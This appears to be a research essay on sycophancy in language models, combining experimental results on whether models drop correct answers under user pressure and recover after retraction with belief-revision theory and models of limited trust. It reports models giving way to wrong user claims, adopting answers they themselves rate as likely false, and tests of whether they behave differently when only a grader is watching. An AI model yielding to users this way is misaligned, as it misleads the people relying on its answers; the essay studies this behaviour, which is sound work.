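After either upgrade, a model that believed the user was wrong should return to its first answer once the user admits the mistake. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this recovery in seven open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Earlier benchmarks such as SycEval measured whether models keep giving way, not whether they recover.

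Each test used a multiple-choice question from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, or from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic questions. The user argued for one wrong option over several turns, with increasing insistence, and then tried to undo the effect. Shnaidman compared the probability of that option with its probability in a conversation without pressure. The table shows the averages for four of the models when the user asked them to ignore the earlier preference and answer from factual knowledge.

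| Model | TruthfulQA: no pressure | Under pressure | After the request | MMLU-Pro: no pressure | Under pressure | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The two larger Qwen models recovered almost fully on TruthfulQA, while Mistral barely changed on MMLU-Pro. Across all seven models and both benchmarks, 27% of answers were right without pressure and wrong after the request.

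Asking a model to ignore a claim is closer to saying "Forget I said that" than to denying the claim. In another condition, the user retracted the claim ("I was wrong earlier. My previous claim was incorrect"), which is the withdrawal that the upgrades describe. The retraction restored the original behaviour in only two of the fourteen combinations of model and benchmark, the same number as the request to ignore the claim. A stronger system instruction also restored it in two, and asking the model to verify its answer restored it in three.

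The standard for recovery was strict: on average, the probability of the wrong option had to return to within 0.025 of its original value, with further limits on accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and how the probabilities were spread. This is closer to requiring that the whole order return, which neither upgrade guarantees, than to requiring that the first answer return, so twelve failures out of fourteen do not refute the upgrades. The answers that stayed wrong are harder to reconcile with them, although those figures come from the request to ignore the claim, not from the retraction.

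A hard update would explain why a wrong answer survives, but it can't explain why the larger Qwen models recovered almost completely on TruthfulQA, where the user's request did not mention the right answer. Shnaidman also added trusted evidence while leaving the false claims in the conversation, and accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. This result is weaker evidence against a hard update than it looks, because the trusted evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, and a model can repeat an answer it has just been given even if it had ruled that answer out.

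The probability left on the wrong option could in principle help distinguish the two upgrades. After a user names an answer and then withdraws it, conservative upgrades tend to leave that answer higher in the order than it started, and radical upgrades tend to leave it lower. Mistral gave the wrong option a higher probability than it had originally on 89% of the TruthfulQA questions, which resembles the conservative pattern. Qwen2.5-14B did so on only 34%. The comparison is loose because probabilities can change without the ranking changing, and because the user in this condition didn't deny the claim but asked the model to ignore it.

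Another result counts against both upgrades. For five combinations in which a lot of the user's influence remained, Shnaidman removed the user's messages step by step. The excess probability on the wrong option fell from 0.46 to 0.41 without the most insistent message, to 0.28 without the next one as well, and to zero only when none were left. Under either upgrade, repeating a claim adds nothing, so a single remaining message should have had the full effect. Effects that build up fit a numerical policy better. However, the messages differed in force. The conversations also contained the model's own replies, so some of the remaining excess may come from a tendency to stay consistent with them.

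Deleting the pressure from the conversation restored all fourteen combinations. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored eleven, and rebuilding the facts of the task restored twelve. This agrees with the logical result that undoing a claim requires a record of the earlier state, since the procedure removes the claim and recomputes the answer. He et al. found a similar benefit on long streams of facts in which later entries replace 35–40% of the earlier ones. When their tracker supplied the current facts, accuracy on simple questions rose from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%.

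The operations change beliefs only in response to an announcement, so acceptance of a claim should not change when its source merely stops making it. In the simulated social networks of *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an agent spread a fabricated claim for five rounds and then left. Its articles stayed online and the other agents kept their memories. Among agents running on Qwen3-8B, acceptance of one set of claims was 95.5% both when the fabricator left and five rounds later.

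### Does the change spread to related answers?

A model that now believes Australia's capital is Sydney should also change some other answers, perhaps placing the federal parliament there, whereas one that only repeats the user's answer would still place parliament in Canberra.

No study appears to have tested this directly for false claims by users. The collateral damage in *AGM-Bench* shows that changes can reach too far, but the benchmark uses logic problems, not conversations about facts. Shnaidman tested whether pressure moves models towards an answer or only towards its letter. When the options were reordered after the pressure, models chose the old letter at about the rate expected by chance, but still favoured the user's answer under its new letter. The models were therefore not just repeating a letter, but this doesn't show that they drew any conclusions from the answer.

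### Can the old answer still be read inside the model?

If a model answers "Sydney" while its internal activations still mark Canberra as correct, the answer may be mere assertion. Tran trained a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct. He then applied it unchanged to the answers the model gave after the user's message.

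Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, rather than the truth. The probe's reading fell when the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, as we would expect if the probe tracked truth, but it rose when the model kept a wrong answer after the user had merely asked again. This pattern held on new questions only for Qwen2.5-7B and, with some adjustment, Llama-3-8B. So we can't use the probe to tell whether the earlier answer is still there.

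The same experiment contains better evidence for mere assertion. Tran also asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability of "true". Where the user had talked the model out of a correct answer, this probability was on average 0.85 lower for the new answer than for the old one. The model had adopted an answer that it then rated as very probably false, whereas an upgrade would have made it believe the answer. This evidence is weaker if the user's objection no longer influenced the model when it assessed its answer. If the model judged the answer as though for the first time, the low rating shows only that the conversation had not changed its weights, which no conversation does.

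*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses a regression to predict how far reasoning models lean towards a user's wrong suggestion. From activations at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning, the regression estimated the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and the suggested one. It explained 74% of the variation in a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 48% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. The researchers suspect that the model actively suppresses the correct answer. However, the regression predicts the balance between two answers specified in advance, so it does not recover a hidden answer. Its success is at least as consistent with a graded change in plausibility as with suppression.

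The capitulation direction has a similar limitation. It indicates that a model is giving way, and removing it makes the model keep some of its answers, but it could accompany a real change of view as easily as a polite pretence. It was also too weak to use in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, where it separated giving way from standing firm only slightly better than chance, though it became usable in larger models.

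Researchers can also look for pretence in a model's behaviour. Shapira and colleagues told their four frontier models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The models shifted towards the user's wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions. The researchers had checked that the models understood who the audience was and could act on that information when it was relevant. If the shift were flattery meant for the user, it should have been smaller when only the grader would see the answer.

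This is strong evidence against one kind of mere assertion in recent models, but it does not rule out another kind, in which a model treats the user's statement as a premise of the task and would do so for any reader. Tran's self-assessment result suggests the opposite, but it comes from a small model of an older generation, so both findings can be right.

### Does training against sycophancy make trust selective?

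A developer who wants a model to stop giving way to its users could lower its trust in everyone, so that it changes its position less regardless of who is speaking or what they offer in support. Or the developer could make its trust selective, so that it ignores bare assertions but still accepts good evidence. In Rodenhäuser's terms, selective trust is a policy with a condition attached.

Ma and colleagues measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user wrote "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong one, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when it received a supporting passage. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 70.5% of its correct answers, Llama 3.2 3B 73.6%, Gemma 3 4B 49.9% and Qwen3 8B 17.1%. The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. The preferred response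 kept the correct answer under pressure.

The effect on Llama 3.1 depended on the subject matter:

| Change in percentage points | EX-FEVER (checking claims) | PopQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives way to bare pressure | −32.9 | −41.9 |
| Corrects an error after a reference note | −53.7 | +9.6 |
| Corrects an error after the same note from the user | −48.9 | +11.3 |

On EX-FEVER, the training made the model less trusting overall and prevented more good corrections than bad retreats. On PopQA, it made the model more selective. Some loss of updating was more common, occurring on three of the four datasets for each of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma. Qwen3, by contrast, yielded more often after the training on all four datasets. Training for both goals together still failed to improve both abilities in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset.

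The corrections may not be rational. Tran gave four models a retrieved sentence after an error that persisted when the question was repeated. The models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the right answer and 20 of 330 when it did not. A model might make the first set of corrections by copying a likely-looking name from the sentence. If so, learning to resist the user's suggestions would make it resist the sentence too.

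Shapira and colleagues found the same coupling in recent models. In half of the questions used for this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the claim supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source made the same suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 is harder to mislead or correct than Sonnet 5, and it distinguished less between the user and the credible source. Prompts that warned the frontier models only about deferring to the user made them follow both the user and credible sources less often, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

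The coupling extends to the models' internal parts. In each of two open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users and also learned less from experts, reference works and tools, although their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples reproduced 70–85% of the original weights, so the two behaviours share a substantial number of weights but far from all. Ma and colleagues likewise found that 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour on TruthfulQA were the same.

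These models therefore do not seem to store their trust in the user as a separate quantity that training can reduce. But the overlap is only partial, which leaves some room for selective trust. Ma and colleagues calculated the directions in which pressure and evidence push a model's activations, removed the shared part, and steered the models with what remained. In 10 of 36 settings, up from 5, the model then corrected more of its errors and gave way to pressure no more than before.

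## Is a stronger upgrade a more sycophantic one?

A shift is sycophantic when the evidence in the user's statement does not warrant it, and an upgrade describes only how much of the model's ranking changes. A radical upgrade is therefore not necessarily more sycophantic than a conservative one, even though the conservative upgrade changes only as much of the ranking as it must.

Suppose a model wrongly ranks Sydney as the most likely capital of Australia, followed by Canberra and then Melbourne. An expert on Australian government tells it, "It is not Sydney". A radical upgrade gives the order Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, which is a large change made for a good reason. Now suppose a model correctly ranks Canberra first, then Sydney, then Melbourne, and a user with only a vague feeling says, "It is not Canberra". A conservative upgrade gives Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne. This change is smaller,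 but it is the sycophantic one, because the model gave up a correct answer without good reason.

With a conservative upgrade, a listener can also concede too little. The expert's listener would have reached the right answer but still ranked Sydney second, ahead of Melbourne, even though the expert had just ruled Sydney out.

How much an upgrade changes a model's ranking depends on the user's claim as well as the type of upgrade. A ranking of ten cities without ties has 45 pairs. If the user says the answer is not the top city, a conservative upgrade reverses one pair and a radical upgrade reverses nine. If the user says the answer is the tenth city, both upgrades reverse nine.

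A radical upgrade with a false claim does more damage lower in the ranking than a conservative one, although the immediate answer is the same. If the claim is true, the more thorough reordering helps the model, and there are theorems about how much.

### Learning from a user who tells the truth

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets ask in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (2019) which ways of revising beliefs lead to the truth in the long run. Their learner receives an endless stream of observations, one at a time. The stream is *sound* if every observation is true, and *complete* if every true observation the learner could make eventually appears. The learner *identifies* the actual world *in the limit* if, after finitely many observations, it ranks that world alone at the top and never changes its mind again, even if it doesn't know that it has reached this point.

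A problem is learnable if some method, of any kind, would identify the actual world, whichever of the possible worlds that is. A way of revising beliefs is *universal* if it can solve every learnable problem from a suitable starting order. The starting order may differ between problems, but within a problem the same one has to work whichever world is actual.

For example, suppose a user is reading a grandmother's old letters and tells a language model whenever a letter shows that she lived in Sydney, or that she lived in Melbourne. The letters never show where she did not live. The model considers three possibilities: she lived only in Sydney, only in Melbourne, or in both.

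With radical upgrades, the model can start with "both" ranked last. If she lived only in Sydney, the user says only "She lived in Sydney", and the model settles on "Sydney only". If she lived in both cities, the user eventually reports both, and "both" moves to the top and stays there because it is the only possibility that fits everything the user has said. Hard updates lead to the same answers.

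Conservative upgrades fail when they start from the same order. When the user mentions Sydney, the model believes "Sydney only". When the user mentions Melbourne, it switches to "Melbourne only", and it switches back when the next letter from Sydney comes up. It never reaches "both", because a single-city possibility always fits the latest report and ranks higher than "both".

No other starting order helps. If "both" started level with "Sydney only" or above it, the model could never settle on "Sydney only" when that was the truth, because "She lived in Sydney" is true in either world and cannot separate them. The same goes for Melbourne. So "both" has to start below the other two, and conservative upgrades then never raise it.

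Baltag and colleagues use a three-world problem with this structure to prove that conservative upgrade, which they call minimal revision, is not universal. They attribute this weakness to the fact that a claim the agent already believes doesn't change the order. If a model already believes "Sydney only", another letter from Sydney leaves its order unchanged, so a single letter from Melbourne is enough to undo the effect of all the Sydney letters.

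Hard update and radical upgrade, by contrast, are universal. The proof uses *tell-tales*, an idea from Dana Angluin's work on learning. A tell-tale for a world is a finite set of observations, all true in that world, such that any other world that fits them also allows some observation the first world rules out. The tell-tale for "Sydney only" is the single report "She lived in Sydney". "Both" fits that report too, but also allows a report about Melbourne. Every world in a learnable problem has a tell-tale, and Baltag and colleagues show how to choose the tell-tales so that each world can rank above every other world that fits its tell-tale. Once the learner has observed the whole tell-tale of the actual world, hard updates have deleted every world that ranked above it, and radical upgrades have moved those worlds below it.

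Some problems with infinitely many worlds need a starting order with no most plausible world. Suppose the user is thinking of a whole number and reveals only upper bounds, such as "It is at most 10". The learner should always guess the largest number that fits, so larger numbers must be more plausible, and no number is the most plausible until the user gives a bound. This difficulty does not arise when the model chooses from a finite list of cities.

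### Learning from a user who makes mistakes

A user can correct a mistake only by denying an earlier claim. So suppose the grandmother also left a diary, from which the user can report that she never lived in Melbourne, or that she never lived in Sydney. This adds a fourth possibility, that she lived in neither city.

Denials help conservative upgrades even when all the user's reports are true. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* proves that, with finitely many worlds and only true reports, conservative upgrades can solve every problem in which the user can deny whatever they can assert. Baltag and colleagues had offered a finite counterexample, but their list of observations omits the required denials. Conservative upgrades still fail on some problems of this kind with infinitely many worlds.

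In the four-world problem, conservative upgrades are reliable only when the model starts with all four possibilities tied. Suppose the model instead ranks them, from most to least plausible, as neither, Sydney only, Melbourne only, both. If the grandmother lived in both cities and the user keeps reporting one and then the other, the model again switches between the two single-city answers.

Baltag and colleagues then allow mistakes. They call a stream *fair* if it is complete, contains only finitely many errors, and follows every error at some point with its denial. Hard update fails as soon as a false report deletes the actual world. Conservative upgrade can fail even from a complete tie, as an example from *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* shows. Here it is in terms of the letters, with a grandmother who lived in Sydney but not in Melbourne:

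| The user reports | True? | Order after a conservative upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| She lived in Melbourne | no | Melbourne only = both, Sydney only = neither |
| She never lived in Sydney | no | Melbourne only, both, Sydney only = neither |
| She lived in Sydney | yes | both, Melbourne only, Sydney only = neither |
| She never lived in Melbourne | yes | Sydney only = neither, both, Melbourne only |

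The user has corrected both mistakes, but the model no longer has a belief either way about whether she lived in Sydney. If the user then only repeats the last report, the model never regains one. With radical upgrades, the same four reports would make "Sydney only" the single most plausible possibility.

Radical upgrade succeeds on every fair stream of this kind because each correction cancels the earlier mistake, as Liberatore's result on withdrawals implies. After the last correction, the order is the same as if the user had made only the true reports. Radical upgrade is the only one of the three operations that is universal for fair streams.

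The mistakes can also be the model's. In *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023) study agents that misinterpret some of what they observe, and find that conservative upgrade is sensitive to error in this setting too.

The guarantee for radical upgrade fails if the user never corrects a mistake. Suppose a user correctly says "It is Canberra", later says "It is Sydney" by mistake, and from then on only repeats that it is not Melbourne. The model answers "Sydney" forever, because the true claim came before the false one and so could not correct it.

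Sycophantic exchanges tend to break the condition in this way. A user who wrongly objects to "Canberra" and receives an apology has no reason to look it up, so by agreeing, the model makes the correction it depends on less likely. The theorem also sets no time limit for the correction, and the conversation may end first.

### What each policy costs

The argument for conservative upgrades is that they change the agent's earlier views as little as possible. According to van Benthem and Smets, the standard answer in belief revision theory is to accept the new fact and keep as many old beliefs as consistency allows. This argument has some force for a language model, because its ranking of cities draws on a vast amount of text, while the user's objection may be a single sentence. But that difference in evidence is also a reason not to accept the objection at all. A conservative upgrade keeps the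 model's views about its second and third choices but gives up its first, which usually has the most evidence behind it. After several claims, conservative upgrades can also lose information that nobody has disputed.

Semi-trust suits a user who means well but may not know the answer, like the stranger in Rodenhäuser's example who does her best to direct you to the station. You might treat her route as one plausible option and keep others open. But semi-trust only adds worlds to the top rank and never removes any, so a wrong answer that starts there stays there, however many experts contradict it. If three users each name a different one of the three cities, the model ends up ranking all three equally.

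The next table compares the policies when the capital is Canberra. With the expert, the model starts from the order Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, and the expert truthfully denies Sydney and then Melbourne. With the careless user, it starts from Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, and the user says "It is not Canberra". In the last column, the careless user adds, "Sorry, it is Canberra".

| Policy | After the expert's two denials | After the careless denial | After the apology |
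|---|---|---|---|
| Hard update | Canberra | Sydney | no city left |
| Radical upgrade | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
| Conservative upgrade | Sydney | Sydney | Canberra |
| Semi-trust | Sydney or Melbourne | Canberra or Sydney | Canberra or Sydney |
| Ignoring the speaker | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |

No policy gives the right answer in every column. Radical upgrade gives a wrong answer only while the careless user's mistake is uncorrected, and ignoring the speaker does so only when the speaker is the expert. A model has to treat the two speakers differently to be right in every column.

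### Would a mixed policy do better?

Rodenhäuser's mixtures allow a model to combine a condition on topic with one on prior belief. The model could trust users about their own lives but accept their claims about public facts only when it is not already confident of the opposite. Such a mixture describes good deference better than any single operator does, because it treats the user as an authority on some things and not on others.

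The condition about confidence requires probabilities, or at least numerical ranks, because a plausibility order does not record how much more plausible Canberra is than Sydney.

Probabilities also help determine when the model should change its answer. Suppose it gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.2, making Canberra 3.5 times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the user's claim "It is Sydney" should put Sydney ahead only if the user is more than 3.5 times as likely to make it when the capital is Sydney as when it is Canberra. If the model starts with 0.98 and 0.01, that ratio must exceed 98. A user who has just looked up the answer might meet the first threshold, but one who is guessing would meet neither.

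The model's prior belief determines how reliable a user must be to overrule it, and the topic affects whether the user is that reliable. A model could reasonably let a user overrule its confident belief about the street where the user lives, but dismiss the same user's doubts about a chemistry belief it holds much less firmly.

To apply such a policy, the model would need to know several things about its users that it can seldom check:

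- how often people who make this kind of claim on this topic are right;
- whether the user would have said the same thing if it were false, for instance to test the model;
- whether the user has any evidence beyond what the model has already taken into account.

The model would also have to know how far to trust its own confidence, because otherwise the policy protects confident mistakes from correction.

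A user can try to supply some of this by saying, "I am a geographer". But this is another claim from the same user, so the model needs a policy for accepting it before using it to choose a policy for the user's other claims. Anyone can also make this claim, whether or not it is true. A quoted passage is more useful because the model can compare it with other information it has.

### Bias or distrust?

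The same change in a model's answer can reflect a bias towards agreement or a judgement about the user. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, study this ambiguity in economics, where researchers compare people's changes of belief with Bayes' rule and often treat departures from it as biases. Noor and Yang show that a person may depart from the rule, as the researcher applies it, just because they doubt that the information comes from the stated source.

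They describe a source by how probable it makes each message in each possible state of the world. The agent has a degree of trust τ, between 0 and 1, that the message comes from the stated source σ. It attributes the rest of the probability to an alternative theory ρ about where messages come from. It then applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood

τ × σ(message | state) + (1 − τ) × ρ(message | state).

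Suppose a model considers only two cities as Australia's capital, and gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2. A user says, "I checked an atlas, and it is Sydney". The model's conclusion depends on what it assumes about the user.

| The model's assumption | Chance of the message if it is Sydney | Chance of the message if it is Canberra | New probability of Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is guessing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
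| The user has checked an atlas | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Half the probability on an atlas, half on a test in which the user says "Sydney" regardless | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A model that believes the user had an atlas is right to move to 0.69, but it looks sycophantic if the user was guessing. Moving only to 0.30 looks stubborn if the user really did check, even though it is correct for a model that suspects a test. That suspicion would be plausible, since researchers do test language models with false claims.

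This kind of explanation could fit almost any behaviour if we could invent a new alternative theory for each answer. Noor and Yang therefore require τ and ρ to stay fixed while the stated source varies, which makes their account testable. An agent with complete trust considers only the ratio between the likelihoods of a message, so its conclusion stays the same if every likelihood shrinks by the same factor, a property they call *Homogeneity*. An agent with limited trust becomes more suspicious when the message is rarer. For example, if a relative texts you to ask for money, you may worry about the relative, but if an acquaintance sends the same text, you may suspect a scam.

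Noor and Yang prove that an agent that satisfies all their axioms for Bayesian updating except Homogeneity must behave as if it had limited trust in this sense. The prominent non-Bayesian rules they compare all satisfy Homogeneity but violate some other axiom.

We could use this property to test a language model. We tell it that a certain user says "Sydney" 90% of the time when the right answer is Sydney and 10% of the time when it is Canberra. In a separate conversation, we describe a user who seldom answers, and who says "Sydney" 9% of the time when the right answer is Sydney and 1% of the time when it is Canberra. In both cases the claim is nine times as likely if it is true, so a fully trusting model should raise its probability for Sydney from 0.2 to 0.69 both times. A model with the suspicion in the table's last row would move to 0.30 for the first user and 0.21 for the second. If a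 model gives the same wrong probability in both conversations, limited trust of this kind cannot explain its error, and bias becomes the better explanation.

Limited trust also cannot excuse every pattern of updating. A model might move further from its prior when a claim is rarer, even though the likelihood ratio is the same. Noor and Yang prove that no fixed alternative theory can produce this pattern for every stated source. So if a model did this however we described the user, we could not attribute it to a charitable view of users.

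Their account also explains why an agent's trust might depend on what it already believes. In the example with the atlas and the test, hearing "Sydney" lowers the model's trust in the atlas from 0.5 to about 0.21. If the model had started with a probability of 0.98 for Canberra, its trust would have fallen to about 0.10. The surer the model is of its answer, the more an objection lowers its trust in the person who makes it. When the stated source is more accurate than the alternative theory in both states, this pushes agents with strong views further towards those views on average, which resembles confirmation bias. This helps a model that starts with the right answer but makes a mistaken model harder to correct.

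A shift can follow from a judgement about the source and still be unwarranted. Suppose a model treats every objection as though the user had consulted an atlas, when few users have. It calculates correctly from that assumption, but it overestimates the evidence behind the objections, so its shifts are still sycophantic. Replacing its radical upgrades with conservative ones would not help, because it would still accept the objections. It needs a more accurate estimate of how often its users are right.
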